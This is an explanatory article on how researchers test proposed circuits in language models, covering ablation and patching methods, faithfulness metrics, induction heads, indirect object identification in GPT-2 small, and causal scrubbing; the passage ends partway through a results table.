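# How researchers test whether a proposed circuit in a language model is real: induction heads and indirect object identification

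## What a circuit is and how ablation tests it

Mechanistic interpretability studies what the internal parts of a neural network do and how information passes between them to produce the network's outputs. In language models, researchers often propose a circuit, a small part of the network that they think carries out one particular task. Even GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 117 million parameters, has so many parts that a search can easily find a subset that only appears to do the task. Researchers therefore test a proposed circuit by replacing the output of some of the model's parts and measuring how its answers change.

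### From tokens to a graph

The models are transformers, which take in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). At each position, a transformer scores every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next one. These scores are called logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities, so adding 5 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

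Between the tokens and the logits, each position in the text has a vector, a long list of numbers that starts out as an encoding of the token and its place in the sequence. The layers of the network do not overwrite this vector; they add to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream and describe it as a channel through which all the layers communicate. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write its state after layer ℓ as follows, leaving out a rescaling step:

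$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k\right)$$

Here $h_0$ is the starting vector, and the attention and MLP layers at depth $k$ add $\mathrm{Attn}_k$ and $\mathrm{MLP}_k$ to it, respectively. A final matrix converts the finished sum into logits.

An attention layer consists of several attention heads working in parallel, twelve in each of GPT-2 small's twelve layers. A head moves information from one position in the text to another. It computes a query from the vector at the current position and a key from the vector at every position up to and including that one. The better a key matches the query, the more weight its position gets. The head then combines the vectors in proportion to their weights, applies a fixed linear transformation with its own separate parameters, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. Elhage and colleagues showed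 that researchers can study these two steps separately, for instance by freezing the attention weights and examining what the head would add to the stream given them. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer applies the same non-linear transformation to each position's vector separately, so it moves no information between positions.

Each component's input is the sum of the starting vector and the outputs of all earlier components, so we can draw each contribution as an arrow. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) defines the computation graph this way. Its nodes are the attention heads, the MLP layers, the input embeddings and the output logits, and an edge runs from one node to another if the second takes the first one's output as an input. A circuit is a subgraph that connects input to output, and its complement is everything outside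 it.

Replacing a node's output changes what every later component receives, whereas replacing what travels along an edge changes the input of only one component. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, describe a finer level, in which researchers intervene on whole paths from input to output, but the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, so the method is often impractical. Some circuits are also tied to positions in the text, so a head belongs to the circuit at one word and to the complement at all the others.

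### The two test cases

Elhage and colleagues found induction heads in transformers with only two layers and no MLPs. If a text contains the token A followed by B, and A appears again later, an induction head at the second A attends to B and raises B's logit. It relies on a head in an earlier layer that records, at each position, which token came just before. The induction head uses this record to find a position whose predecessor was A. The rule holds for any A and B, so researchers can test it on repeated strings of random tokens, where knowledge of English doesn't help the model. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) argued in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that induction heads might account for most in-context learning, meaning the way a model's predictions improve as it gets further into a text. They considered their evidence strong and causal for small attention-only models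 but only correlational for large ones. Induction heads were an obvious thing to test because the mechanism was simple and the claim about it was important.

Indirect object identification, or IOI, is the task of completing a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) generated such sentences from 15 templates and traced how GPT-2 small completes them. Across 100,000 examples, the model preferred the right name to the repeated one 99.3% of the time. They picked the task because it uses ordinary English and a short algorithm can solve it. The algorithm finds the names, discards the one that occurs twice, and outputs the one that remains. Their circuit has 26 attention heads, including name mover heads, which copy a name they attend to into the output, and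 two induction heads. They also published three numerical criteria for judging the circuit, which gave later researchers specific measurements to repeat or dispute.

It also matters that a small model can do the task, because there is little point in looking for the circuit behind an ability the model lacks. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, reports that GPT-2 small completes 92% of the benchmark's IOI sentences correctly, but correctly answers at most 10% of the arithmetic problems and at most 6% of the multiple-choice questions.

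### What ablation removes and what it leaves

Drawing a circuit on the graph is not enough to run it. Shi and colleagues point out that if an edge is missing, the node at its far end still needs an input, which the experimenter has to supply. Ablation means supplying a replacement that no longer carries information about the text. For example, the output of a name mover head at the last position of the sentence about Mary and John may carry the particular name Mary, and also the more general fact that a name belongs there. The output also has an average level, which later layers may rely on simply because it is always present.

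Zero ablation replaces the head's output with zeros, which removes too much. Zero is an arbitrary value, as Wang and colleagues note, and if later parts of the model use the head's average output as a constant offset, zeroing it does damage unrelated to Mary. They also found that zero ablation gave noisy results.

Mean ablation replaces a head's output with its average output over a set of reference sentences. The average preserves only what the sentences have in common, so the choice of set determines what the ablation removes. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi gave a drink to". No name repeats within a sentence in this set, known as the ABC distribution, so the ablation removes information about repetition as well as the names' identities. It preserves the grammar and the expectation of a name. Averaging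 over IOI sentences would have removed the names' identities but kept the fact that one name occurs twice, which is a good part of the solution. Wang and colleagues also took a separate average for each template to preserve the grammar, since the word at a given position may be a verb in one template and a noun in another.

Resample ablation, also called patching, uses a second prompt. The experimenter runs the model on it, stores the head's output and pastes that into the run on the original sentence. Mueller and colleagues prefer this method because the component only ever takes a value that it would really take on some input, which neither zeros nor averages guarantee. But the pasted value is not blank. It brings in the second prompt's information, and it removes only what differs between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*,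 go through the possible changes of name for IOI. Applied to the sentence above, whose names run "Mary and John … John", some of them work out like this:

| Names in the second prompt | Information the ablation removes | Information it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Mary and John … Mary | Which name is the answer, and whether it stands first or second | That one of the two names is repeated |
| John and Mary … Mary | Which name is the answer | That the answer stands first, and that the other name is repeated |
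| Alice and Bob … Bob | Who the people are | That the answer stands first, and that the other name is repeated |
| Alice and Bob … Charlie | Who the people are, and that a name is repeated | The grammar, and that a name comes next |

A head that signals only the position of the repeated name gives much the same output for "Alice and Bob … Bob" as for the original prompt. Replacing one output with the other therefore has little effect, and an experimenter who used only "Alice and Bob … Bob" for the replacement would wrongly conclude that the head plays no part in the task.

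Researchers can also patch in the opposite direction, running the model on the altered prompt and pasting in activations from the original to see whether the right answer comes back. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that this test and ablation can point to different components. If two heads are both needed, ablating either one breaks the behaviour, but restoring only one doesn't bring it back. If either head is enough by itself, restoring one does bring the behaviour back, while ablating them one at a time makes both look useless. Restoring a component late in the model can also mislead because its output already includes the results of earlier components, so a single head may seem to do the whole task.

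### Scoring a circuit

To test a circuit by ablation, the experimenter ablates everything outside it and compares the result with the intact model. The usual measure for IOI is the logit difference, the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. It averages 3.56 in GPT-2 small. Because softmax exponentiates logits, a difference of that size makes Mary about 35 times as probable as John. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, recommend the logit difference over probability, partly because probability can miss components that push against the right answer. However, a component that detects that some name must come next, and raises both names' logits equally, does not change the logit difference.

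Faithfulness is the share of the model's score that the circuit recovers. Mueller and colleagues define it as

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is the logit difference, $C$ the circuit, $M$ the full model and $\varnothing$ the model with every component ablated. A value of 0 means that the circuit does no better than the fully ablated model, and a value of 1 that it matches the intact one. The simpler ratio, which Miller and colleagues use for the IOI circuit, is $m(C)/m(M)$ and leaves the ablated baseline out. Some invented numbers show how far the two can part:

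| Circuit | Fully ablated model | Full model | Faithfulness with baseline | Simple ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 4 | 75% | 75% |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 67% | 75% |
| 0 | −4 | 4 | 50% | 0% |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 133% | 125% |

The two formulas agree when the baseline is zero. Resampling with the roles of the names reversed should give a baseline of −4, because the fully ablated model then answers the second prompt and prefers John as strongly as the intact model prefers Mary. A circuit with no preference is halfway between that baseline and the intact model, so it scores 50% by one formula and 0% by the other. A percentage is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the formula and the type of ablation.

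A circuit can score above 100% when the complement contains components that lower the right answer's score, because ablating the complement then lifts the circuit above the full model. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a faithfulness of 3.48, or 348%, for a circuit that handles one kind of temporarily ambiguous sentence in a small model, Pythia-70m. A small denominator can also inflate the figure, as Barez and colleagues note of a closely related ratio. If the full model scores 1.1 and the ablated one 1.0, a circuit that scores 1.3 has a faithfulness of 300%.

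Whether a faithfulness of 133% is better than 100% depends on what the circuit is for. Mueller and colleagues observe that researchers have used faithfulness both to find the parts of a model that help with a task and to find all the parts that affect it, and they propose a separate measure for each purpose. The first averages faithfulness over circuits of many sizes, so higher is better. The second averages the distance of faithfulness from 100% over the same range of sizes, so 133% counts as an error just as 67% does. The second measure is more sensible for deciding whether a circuit is a true account of the model, because a circuit that outperforms the model has left out parts that affect the task.

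Some researchers measure faithfulness without using percentages. Shi and colleagues measure it as a distance between the circuit and the model, so lower values are better. Others compare the full probability distributions over the next token, which also detects changes that don't affect the logit difference between the two names.

### How a proposed circuit can be an artefact

The most obvious way a circuit can fail is by not reproducing the behaviour. Researchers can detect this by ablating everything outside the circuit and computing faithfulness, but they need a comparison to judge whether the score is good. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared each of 75 circuits with 100 random sets of edges of the same size, and every circuit did better than all of its random sets. This is a weak test, since random edges rarely form a working circuit, but a circuit that fails it is not worth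 considering further.

A circuit may be able to do a task even if the model doesn't use it, and running the circuit in isolation cannot reveal this. Researchers therefore ablate the circuit, keep its complement and check whether the ability disappears. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) calls the score that remains after this ablation "completeness", with 0 as the ideal, though the term's original meaning, explained below, is different. If the ability survives, the model may never have used the circuit, or other components may have compensated for the loss, which is known as self-repair. Heimersheim and Nanda cite work in which the backup restored about 70% of the missing effect. If the ability disappears, the result is more informative, provided that the circuit isn't just full of components that every task needs. Barez and colleagues suggest ruling that out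 by measuring the ablation's effect on unrelated behaviours.

A faithful circuit can still include any number of heads that contribute nothing. The whole model, for example, is a perfectly faithful circuit. To find these idle heads, researchers test for minimality by removing one part of the circuit at a time and checking that performance changes. Redundancy also complicates this test, because removing a useful head may have little effect while a backup head is present. Wang and colleagues therefore allow knocking out other parts of the circuit first. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* uses "minimality" to mean the share of the model's edges that the circuit contains, which measures the circuit's size but not whether each edge contributes.

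A proposed circuit can also leave out parts that matter, which is harder to detect. Wang and colleagues imagine a model with two identical sub-circuits, either of which is enough to produce the answer. Someone who finds only one of them will measure a faithfulness of 100%. Removing that sub-circuit from both the proposed circuit and the model exposes the omission, because the proposed circuit then has nothing left but the model can still produce the answer with the other copy. They therefore call a circuit complete only if, for every subset $K$ of the circuit, the circuit without $K$ and the model without $K$ perform similarly. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, too many to check in practice, so researchers have to sample them or search for those most likely to reveal a difference.

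In the same imaginary model, two people could each find a different sub-circuit and both report perfect faithfulness. Identifiability is the question of whether the evidence singles out one circuit or leaves several that pass equally well. A good score for one candidate doesn't answer that question. Researchers have to look for alternatives, either by repeating the search with other prompts or settings or by searching directly for a different circuit that does as well, and then put them through the same tests.

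## Identifying induction heads by scores

Researchers have to find a model's induction heads before they can ablate them, and a large model can have more than a thousand attention heads. They usually score every head and select those with the highest scores. A score is more useful the more closely it tracks the underlying mechanism.

### How two heads complete a repeated pair

Suppose that "violet" is the 7th token of a text and "anchor" the 8th, and that "violet" turns up again as the 20th. In the mechanism that Elhage and colleagues worked out, two heads lead the model to predict "anchor" next:

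1. At position 8, a previous-token head in an early layer attends to position 7 and copies "violet" into the residual stream. The vector at position 8 now holds "anchor" together with a record that "violet" came just before it.
2. At position 20, an induction head in a later layer computes its query from the current token, "violet". It computes its keys from the records that the previous-token head left, so the key at position 8 stands for "violet" even though the token there is "anchor". The query and the key match, and the head attends to position 8.
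3. The induction head copies the token at position 8, which raises the logit of "anchor".

Position 7 holds the token "violet" but gets little attention because its key encodes the token at position 6. If no key matches, the head attends to the first token of the text and does nothing useful.

A single head could not do this. It computes its attention from the vectors at positions 8 and 20, and the vector at position 8 contains no information about position 7 unless a head in an earlier layer has added it. This is why one-layer models never form induction heads. Elhage and colleagues call this pairing of heads K-composition, because the earlier head's output feeds into the later head's keys.

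Olsson and colleagues saw evidence in GPT-2 of another mechanism, which they call pointer arithmetic, that gets the same result. In our example, the earlier head at position 20 attends back to the first "violet" and copies that token's position, 7. The induction head shifts that position forward by one and attends to position 8. Measuring only the induction head's attention and its effect on the logits would not distinguish the two mechanisms.

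### Checking the weights

In a small attention-only model, researchers can look for the mechanism in the weights without running the model on any text. To check for copying, they multiply three matrices: the one that turns tokens into vectors, the head's linear transformation, and the one that turns vectors into logits. The product, $M$, has a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the effect of attending to token $j$ on token $i$'s logit. A copying head should have large positive numbers on the diagonal of $M$.

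Elhage and colleagues summarise this huge matrix by its eigenvalues $\lambda_i$. A positive eigenvalue means that some combination of tokens raises its own logits. The summary is

$$\frac{\sum_i \lambda_i}{\sum_i |\lambda_i|}$$

which is near 0 for a random matrix and 1 if every eigenvalue is positive. They warn that a matrix can pass this check without copying every token. A made-up vocabulary of two tokens is enough to see why:

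$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 4 \\ -2 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The eigenvalues are 1 and 3, so the summary gives 1, the highest possible score. But when the head attends to the second token, it lowers that token's logit by 1 and raises the other token's by 4. Elhage and colleagues still regard positive eigenvalues as strong evidence of copying, because they are unlikely to arise by chance and matched the results of manual inspection. However, copying is common even in heads that aren't induction heads. In their one-layer model, 10 of the 12 heads did a significant amount of copying, and none of them was an induction head.

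The check for matching similarly uses the eigenvalues of a matrix that compares the current token with the token before each candidate position, through the previous-token head. Positive eigenvalues mean that the head attends more strongly where the two tokens match. In the two-layer model, every induction head scored at the extreme positive end for both matching and copying.

That result might look circular, because they had first noticed these heads for their strong composition with the previous-token head. They measured composition between an earlier head $h_1$ and a later head $h_2$ as

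$$\frac{\lVert W_{QK}^{h_2} W_{OV}^{h_1} \rVert_F}{\lVert W_{QK}^{h_2} \rVert_F \, \lVert W_{OV}^{h_1} \rVert_F}$$

Here $W_{OV}$ is the transformation that a head applies to what it copies, $W_{QK}$ is the matrix by which it compares queries with keys, and the norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. They then subtracted the value expected for random matrices. The result measures how strongly the later head reads what the earlier one wrote, but not whether the later head attends more to matching tokens or to different ones, so the positive eigenvalues added new information.

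However, a software bug had distorted the composition diagram. In the corrected version, the previous-token head mattered as much as before, but two of the induction heads also relied on a head that attends to the last several tokens. The two-head circuit was therefore incomplete even in the model used to illustrate it.

### Scores on repeated random tokens

Weights are much harder to interpret in models with MLP layers, so Olsson and colleagues identified induction heads by their behaviour on repeated random tokens. They used one score for how much a head attends to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence (prefix matching), and another for how much the head raises that token's logit (copying).

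For the prefix-matching score, they drew 25 random tokens, leaving out the most and least common ones, and repeated the string four times after a start-of-sequence token. The score is the average attention from each token to the tokens that followed its earlier occurrences. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, use a version that is easier to write down. They take 50 random tokens $r_1, \dots, r_{50}$, follow them with a second copy $r'_1, \dots, r'_{50}$, and compute

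$$S = \sum_{i=1}^{50} a_{r'_i \to r_{i+1}}$$

where $a$ is the attention weight from the $i$-th token of the second copy to the token after its twin in the first. They divide by the total attention, so the result lies between 0 and 1, and average it over 1,000 random sequences.

To calculate the copying score, Olsson and colleagues computed a head's direct contribution to the logits of the tokens in a random sequence, subtracted the mean, and set negative values to zero. They then compared the boost to the attended token with the boost to all the tokens in the sequence. The score ranges from −1, when the head boosts only other tokens, to 1, when it boosts only the attended token.

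They gave scores for three heads in a model with 13 billion parameters:

| What the head does on ordinary or structured text | Copying | Prefix matching |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats earlier phrases word for word | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Helps to translate between English, French and German | 0.20 | 0.85 |
| Matches lines built on the same template | 0.69 | 0.94 |

The translation head's copying score is low. The score only counts direct effects on the logits, and Olsson and colleagues guess that later layers have to process the head's output further.

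Some later researchers have dropped the copying score. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) ranks heads by prefix matching alone, citing an experiment in which Bansal and colleagues removed heads in ascending order of copying score. The model's total copying capacity fell almost linearly from the first heads removed, which suggests that nearly every head does some copying. Crosbie and Shutova (2024) also use only prefix matching in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*. They found that about 3% of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3-8B scored 0.3 or more, and some reached 0.98. The scores form a continuum with no obvious cut-off, so researchers often count the top 1%, 2% or 3% of heads as induction heads.

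### What a high score leaves open

A high prefix-matching score is good evidence that a head attends to the right token in repeated random text, but it is not good evidence of how the head finds that token. K-composition and pointer arithmetic are different circuits that use different earlier heads, and both could produce the same score. Crosbie and Shutova acknowledge this and call the heads they study behavioural induction heads.

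The score also doesn't show what the head does on ordinary text. To test the template-matching head in the table, Olsson and colleagues gave the model lines such as "March snake: 0" and "June grape: 1", where the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. At the colon, about 65% of the head's attention went to earlier lines of the same type, even when the words were different. The head may be doing induction on categories, with literal copying as a special case, or induction may be only one of several things it does. The score on random tokens can't distinguish these possibilities.

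Researchers can test how much of a head's work is induction by replacing its attention pattern with the one the theory predicts. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, a research organisation, described such an experiment in a comment published with the paper by Olsson and colleagues. He and his colleagues measured how much of the increase in loss from ablating a head in two-layer attention-only models they could avoid by giving the head an idealised attention pattern instead. For the previous-token head, attention to exactly the previous token recovered 99% of the loss difference. For the induction head, attention to exact matches, or to the first token, recovered only about 65%. Allowing for heads that match the last two tokens (A B C … A B) recovered another 10%. About a quarter of the induction head's contribution remained unexplained, and causal scrubbing can examine it more closely.

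The score can also miss heads. Olsson and colleagues note that without a start-of-sequence token, some heads that did prefix matching on real text got abnormally low scores on the test strings. Random tokens are also a poor test for a head that copies meanings, because they have no meaning. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) describe concept-level induction heads, which attend to the ends of multi-token words and copy whole words. When they ablated the token-level induction heads, models paraphrased text that they would otherwise have copied word for word. This is good causal evidence that token-level heads copy text verbatim, and it also means that a model can reproduce the content of a text without those heads.

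### The evidence on in-context learning

Olsson and colleagues argued that some heads do induction and that induction explains in-context learning, but a reader can accept the first claim and doubt the second. Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by how much lower a model's loss is at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next.

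The researchers studied 34 models in four series. In two of the series, the models had one to six layers, with MLPs in one series and without them in the other, and the researchers saved each model 200 times during training. A third series had larger models, from 13 million to 13 billion parameters, each saved only 14 or 15 times. The models in the last series had one or two layers and an altered architecture.

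In every model with more than one layer, in-context learning appeared abruptly, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. The difference in loss between early and late tokens rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 nats and then stayed there. At 0.4 nats, the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability late in the text as early on. Heads with high prefix-matching scores appeared during the same period, while the one-layer model developed neither these heads nor in-context learning.

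The two changes may appear together because they have a common cause. Olsson and colleagues suggest that the model may be learning to combine heads across layers at this point, which would make induction possible along with many other mechanisms. They also note that 15 snapshots are too few to time a change precisely, and that a constant score after the jump doesn't mean the same mechanism keeps producing it.

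They therefore changed the architecture so that a head could do induction without a previous-token head. Each head mixed the key at position $j$ with the key at the position before, in a proportion set by a learned parameter $\alpha$:

$$k_j \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}$$

The function $\sigma$ keeps the proportion between 0 and 1. If induction heads cause the jump, one-layer models should now show it too, and two-layer models might show it sooner. Both happened, which is better evidence than the timing alone because the theory predicted these results. But mixed keys give every head information about neighbouring tokens, which might help with things besides induction. Olsson and colleagues conclude only that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for the jump, and that larger models may have other mechanisms.

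The strongest evidence in "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" came from more than 50,000 ablations of single heads in the small models. The researchers ran the model once and saved its attention patterns, then ran it again with one head's output set to zero and all the attention patterns held at their saved values. In the small attention-only models, almost all the in-context learning seemed to come from the induction heads. Ablating most other heads increased the measure of in-context learning, because context can improve a model's predictions more when the model is worse at ordinary prediction.

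A previous-token head contributes mainly by influencing where the induction head attends. This method keeps the saved attention patterns fixed, so it can show that the induction head matters while making the previous-token head look unimportant, even though both are part of the circuit.

Olsson and colleagues did not ablate heads in their larger models, where the cost would have been much higher. They graded their best evidence as follows:

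| Claim about induction heads | Small, attention only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They contribute most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

"Medium" seems generous for the bottom right cell. The paper rates its architecture experiment as weak evidence about large models, and the argument from small models to large ones rests on analogy. The difference in loss used to measure in-context learning was also about the same after the jump in a two-layer model as in one with 13 billion parameters, because large models gain most of their advantage within the first ten tokens. The measure therefore probably misses much of what people mean by in-context learning.

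### Few-shot tasks

In-context learning more often means few-shot learning, in which the prompt contains several worked examples and the model has to apply their pattern to a new case. Crosbie and Shutova directly tested the role of induction heads in few-shot learning in Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. They mean-ablated the heads with the highest prefix-matching scores, using means computed over ordinary English text. As a control, they ablated the same number of random heads from the same layers.

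In one task the model had to label a string of letters "Foo" if it alternated, like X H X H, and "Bar" if it was random. In another, "Foo" meant a fruit followed by an animal and "Bar" a piece of furniture followed by a profession. They also blocked the induction pattern alone, by preventing the same heads from attending to tokens that directly followed similar ones. These are the accuracies in per cent with ten examples in the prompt, where guessing gives about 50:

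| Model and task | Intact | Top 1% ablated | Random 1% ablated | Top 3% ablated | Random 3% ablated | Pattern blocked in top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, letters | 91.3 | 59.7 | 85.9 | 51.5 | 79.7 | 58.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, word pairs | 99.4 | 96.2 | 99.3 | 69.4 | 98.3 | 82.2 |
| InternLM2-20B, letters | 88.1 | 73.4 | 86.9 | 72.5 | 84.1 | 61.2 |
| InternLM2-20B, word pairs | 95.6 | 90.0 | 94.6 | 89.1 | 96.3 | 83.3 |

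Ablating about ten of Llama's 1,024 heads removed most of its ability on the letter task, while ablating random heads from the same layers had far less effect. Blocking only the heads' induction pattern caused much of the same loss, so their importance depends at least partly on where they attend. In InternLM2-20B, blocking the pattern hurt performance even more than ablating the heads. Crosbie and Shutova take this as a sign that the heads depend heavily on the pattern. It could also be a side effect of the method, since a head that can't attend to its usual target must attend to something else and may add misleading information.

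Crosbie and Shutova measured how much ten examples improved a model's performance on standard language tasks, with and without its induction heads. When Llama had to tell subjective sentences from objective ones, ablating the top-scoring 1% of heads removed 63.8% of the improvement, while ablating random heads removed 11.8%. When it judged the sentiment of film reviews, ablating the top 1% removed 113%, which means that the model did worse with examples than without. On hate-speech detection, however, ablating the top 1% had no more effect than ablating random heads. Crosbie and Shutova acknowledge that ablating one mechanism can't rule out a role for others.

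Yin and Steinhardt tested a rival explanation based on function-vector heads. Such a head carries a compact representation of the task that the examples demonstrate, such as "capitalise the word". To find these heads, they averaged each head's output over prompts with correct examples, then inserted that average into prompts whose example answers they had shuffled. A head's function-vector score is the resulting increase in the probability of the right answer.

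A study compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with between 70 million and 7 billion parameters. In seven of the models, no head was in the top 2% on both scores, and in the others the overlap was 5–15%. In most models, though, the top function-vector heads were at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and the top induction heads ranked about as high for function vectors. Ablating the top induction heads therefore also removes some heads that carry function vectors.

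To separate the two, Yin and Steinhardt ablated induction heads while sparing the top 2% of function-vector heads, and then did the reverse. They measured accuracy on 19 tasks with ten examples per prompt. In models with more than a billion parameters, ablating induction heads this way lowered accuracy about as little as ablating random heads, while ablating function-vector heads still lowered it substantially. In the smallest model, the two kinds of head mattered about equally.

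When Yin and Steinhardt repeated the ablations with the measure that Olsson and colleagues had used, the result reversed. In models above 345 million parameters, induction heads affected the difference in loss more than function-vector heads did, though this was less clear in larger models. In the smallest models, neither kind mattered more than random heads, which is hard to reconcile with the strong effects that Olsson and colleagues found in small models. However, the two experiments used different methods. Olsson and colleagues set single heads to zero and held the attention patterns fixed, whereas Yin and Steinhardt replaced the outputs of groups of heads with their averages and excluded heads that also scored highly as the other kind.

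Yin and Steinhardt's results may conflict less with Crosbie and Shutova's than they seem to. When Crosbie and Shutova disabled induction heads, they didn't exclude those that are also function-vector heads, so some of the damage they measured may have come from heads that do both jobs. Their tasks also favour copying. The right answer, "Foo" or "Bar", already appears many times in the prompt, and a head that finds a similar example can copy its label. Yin and Steinhardt's tasks often call for an answer that none of the examples contains, so copying helps little. Induction heads are plausibly important for tasks where the answer can be copied and marginal for tasks where it can't.

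Yin and Steinhardt also found that many function-vector heads start out with high induction scores, which fall later in training as their function-vector scores rise. They never saw a head change in the other direction. They speculate that induction helps models learn the more complex mechanism that later replaces it. If so, induction heads could have caused the abrupt jump that Olsson and colleagues observed, while the trained model's few-shot ability depends mostly on the later mechanism.

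Researchers can also test the causal claim by changing the training data. In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) trained models of 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters on natural text mixed with strings of 20 random tokens, each followed by a copy of itself. At the start of training, they inserted a repeated string before half of the text samples, then steadily reduced that share to zero. They trained the comparison models only on natural text, with the same amount of computation.

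The extra copying practice reliably increased induction-head activity but did not consistently improve few-shot performance. On 14 standard benchmarks, the largest model scored 24.3 with the best of the three mixtures, which also included reversed copies, and 24.2 with natural text alone. On 19 simpler tasks, such as capitalising a word or choosing an item from a list, the largest model did best without any copying practice. When Sabry and Belz ablated the top 2% of induction heads in each layer, performance fell more than when they ablated random heads, and the largest relative drop was in the models trained only on natural text. Those models had less induction activity but depended on it more, so a high average score does not reliably show how much a model depends on its induction heads. Suppressing copying during training would test more directly whether few-shot learning can develop without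 these heads.

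## Testing the induction mechanism by causal scrubbing

Researchers can use an idealised attention pattern to test where an induction head attends, but not what information leads it there. The two-head account includes specific claims about this information, and Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) introduced a method for testing such claims together. The experimenter replaces everything that should be irrelevant under the hypothesis and measures how much worse the model performs.

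### Turning a hypothesis into an experiment

The experimenter writes the model as a computation graph and represents the hypothesis as a second, simpler graph. Each node of the simpler graph corresponds to a component of the model and is labeled with the feature that the component is hypothesized to compute. Under the hypothesis, components with no corresponding node don't matter.

Suppose a small model takes three numbers and has to report whether the first or the second is greater than 3. According to the hypothesis, component A checks the first number, component B checks the second, and component C plays no part. The test then goes as follows:

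1. Pick an input at random, say (5, 6, 7).
2. Working backwards from the output, give each component that matters a different input that agrees with the original on the component's feature. A can have (8, 0, 4), because 8 is greater than 3, just as 5 is.
3. Give C a completely random input. Also randomise whatever supposedly doesn't matter to A and B, such as the second and third numbers on their way into A.
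4. Compute the output from this patchwork, repeat for many inputs, and compare the average loss with the intact model's.

If the hypothesis is right, the combined activations still contain all the information the model relies on, so the loss should stay the same. More specific hypotheses are tested more strictly, because the more activations are irrelevant under a hypothesis, the more the experimenter can replace.

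A component that feeds two others can receive a different input for each. The experimenter can therefore let a previous-token head influence an induction head's keys but not its values.

Most of the induction hypotheses state which inputs matter without assigning features to them, so testing them requires only the real text and one other text for each example. The Redwood researchers paired each example with the same other text in every experiment, which reduced noise when they compared hypotheses.

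### The model and the baseline

The researchers studied a two-layer attention-only model with eight heads per layer. They used attention patterns to identify two induction heads in the second layer, 1.5 and 1.6, and a previous-token head in the first layer, 0.0. The first number is the layer and the second is the head, both counted from zero.

They measured the loss only after tokens for which induction tends to help. To find these tokens, they started from the bigram probability, which is how often B follows A in text generally, and adjusted it for what had followed A earlier in the same text:

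$$P(B \mid A) = \sigma\big(\log P_{\text{bigram}}(B \mid A) - \log P_{\text{bigram}}(\neg B \mid A) + \beta(m - n)\big)$$

Here $m$ is the number of earlier occurrences of A followed by B, $n$ is the number followed by something else, $\beta$ sets the strength of the adjustment, and $\sigma$ converts the result into a probability. The researchers added A to the list if the adjusted formula predicted what came after A better on average than the bigram alone. They did not check whether induction gave the right answer in each case, because they also wanted to explain what determines when the model uses induction.

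The intact model's loss on these examples was 0.160. When the researchers ran the two induction heads on the other text and everything else on the real one, the loss rose to 0.213. The heads therefore account for a difference of 0.053, and a hypothesis scores the share of this difference that it recovers:

$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{0.213 - \text{loss under the hypothesis}}{0.053}$$

### The textbook account

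In the earlier example, "violet" and "anchor" are the 7th and 8th tokens, and "violet" returns as the 20th. The textbook account makes a separate claim about each of the induction head's three inputs:

- **Values.** What the head copies from position 8 depends only on the token there, "anchor". The researchers took that token from the real text and everything the first-layer heads had added to it from the other text. This recovered 90% of the difference.
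- **Keys.** The key at position 8 depends only on what the previous-token head copied from position 7. The researchers took the head's attention weights from the other text, so that it could not adapt them to the sentence. This recovered 79%.
- **Queries.** The query at position 20 depends only on the token "violet". This recovered just 51%.

With all three restrictions applied at once, the model recovered 35% of the 0.053 increase in loss caused by completely scrambling the induction heads' input. Its loss was therefore 0.213 − 0.35 × 0.053, or about 0.194. Supplying only the information in the textbook account still raises the loss by about 0.034.

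The three separate shares multiply to 36%, almost exactly the joint result. Each restriction seems to remove a fixed proportion of the benefit the others leave, which makes sense if the head needs a good query, key and value at the same time. A hypothesis can therefore look fairly accurate when its parts are tested separately and still do badly when they are tested together.

### Refining the hypothesis

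The researchers then let more information through, step by step:

| What the hypothesis allows | Queries | Keys | Values | All three | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% | 0.194 |
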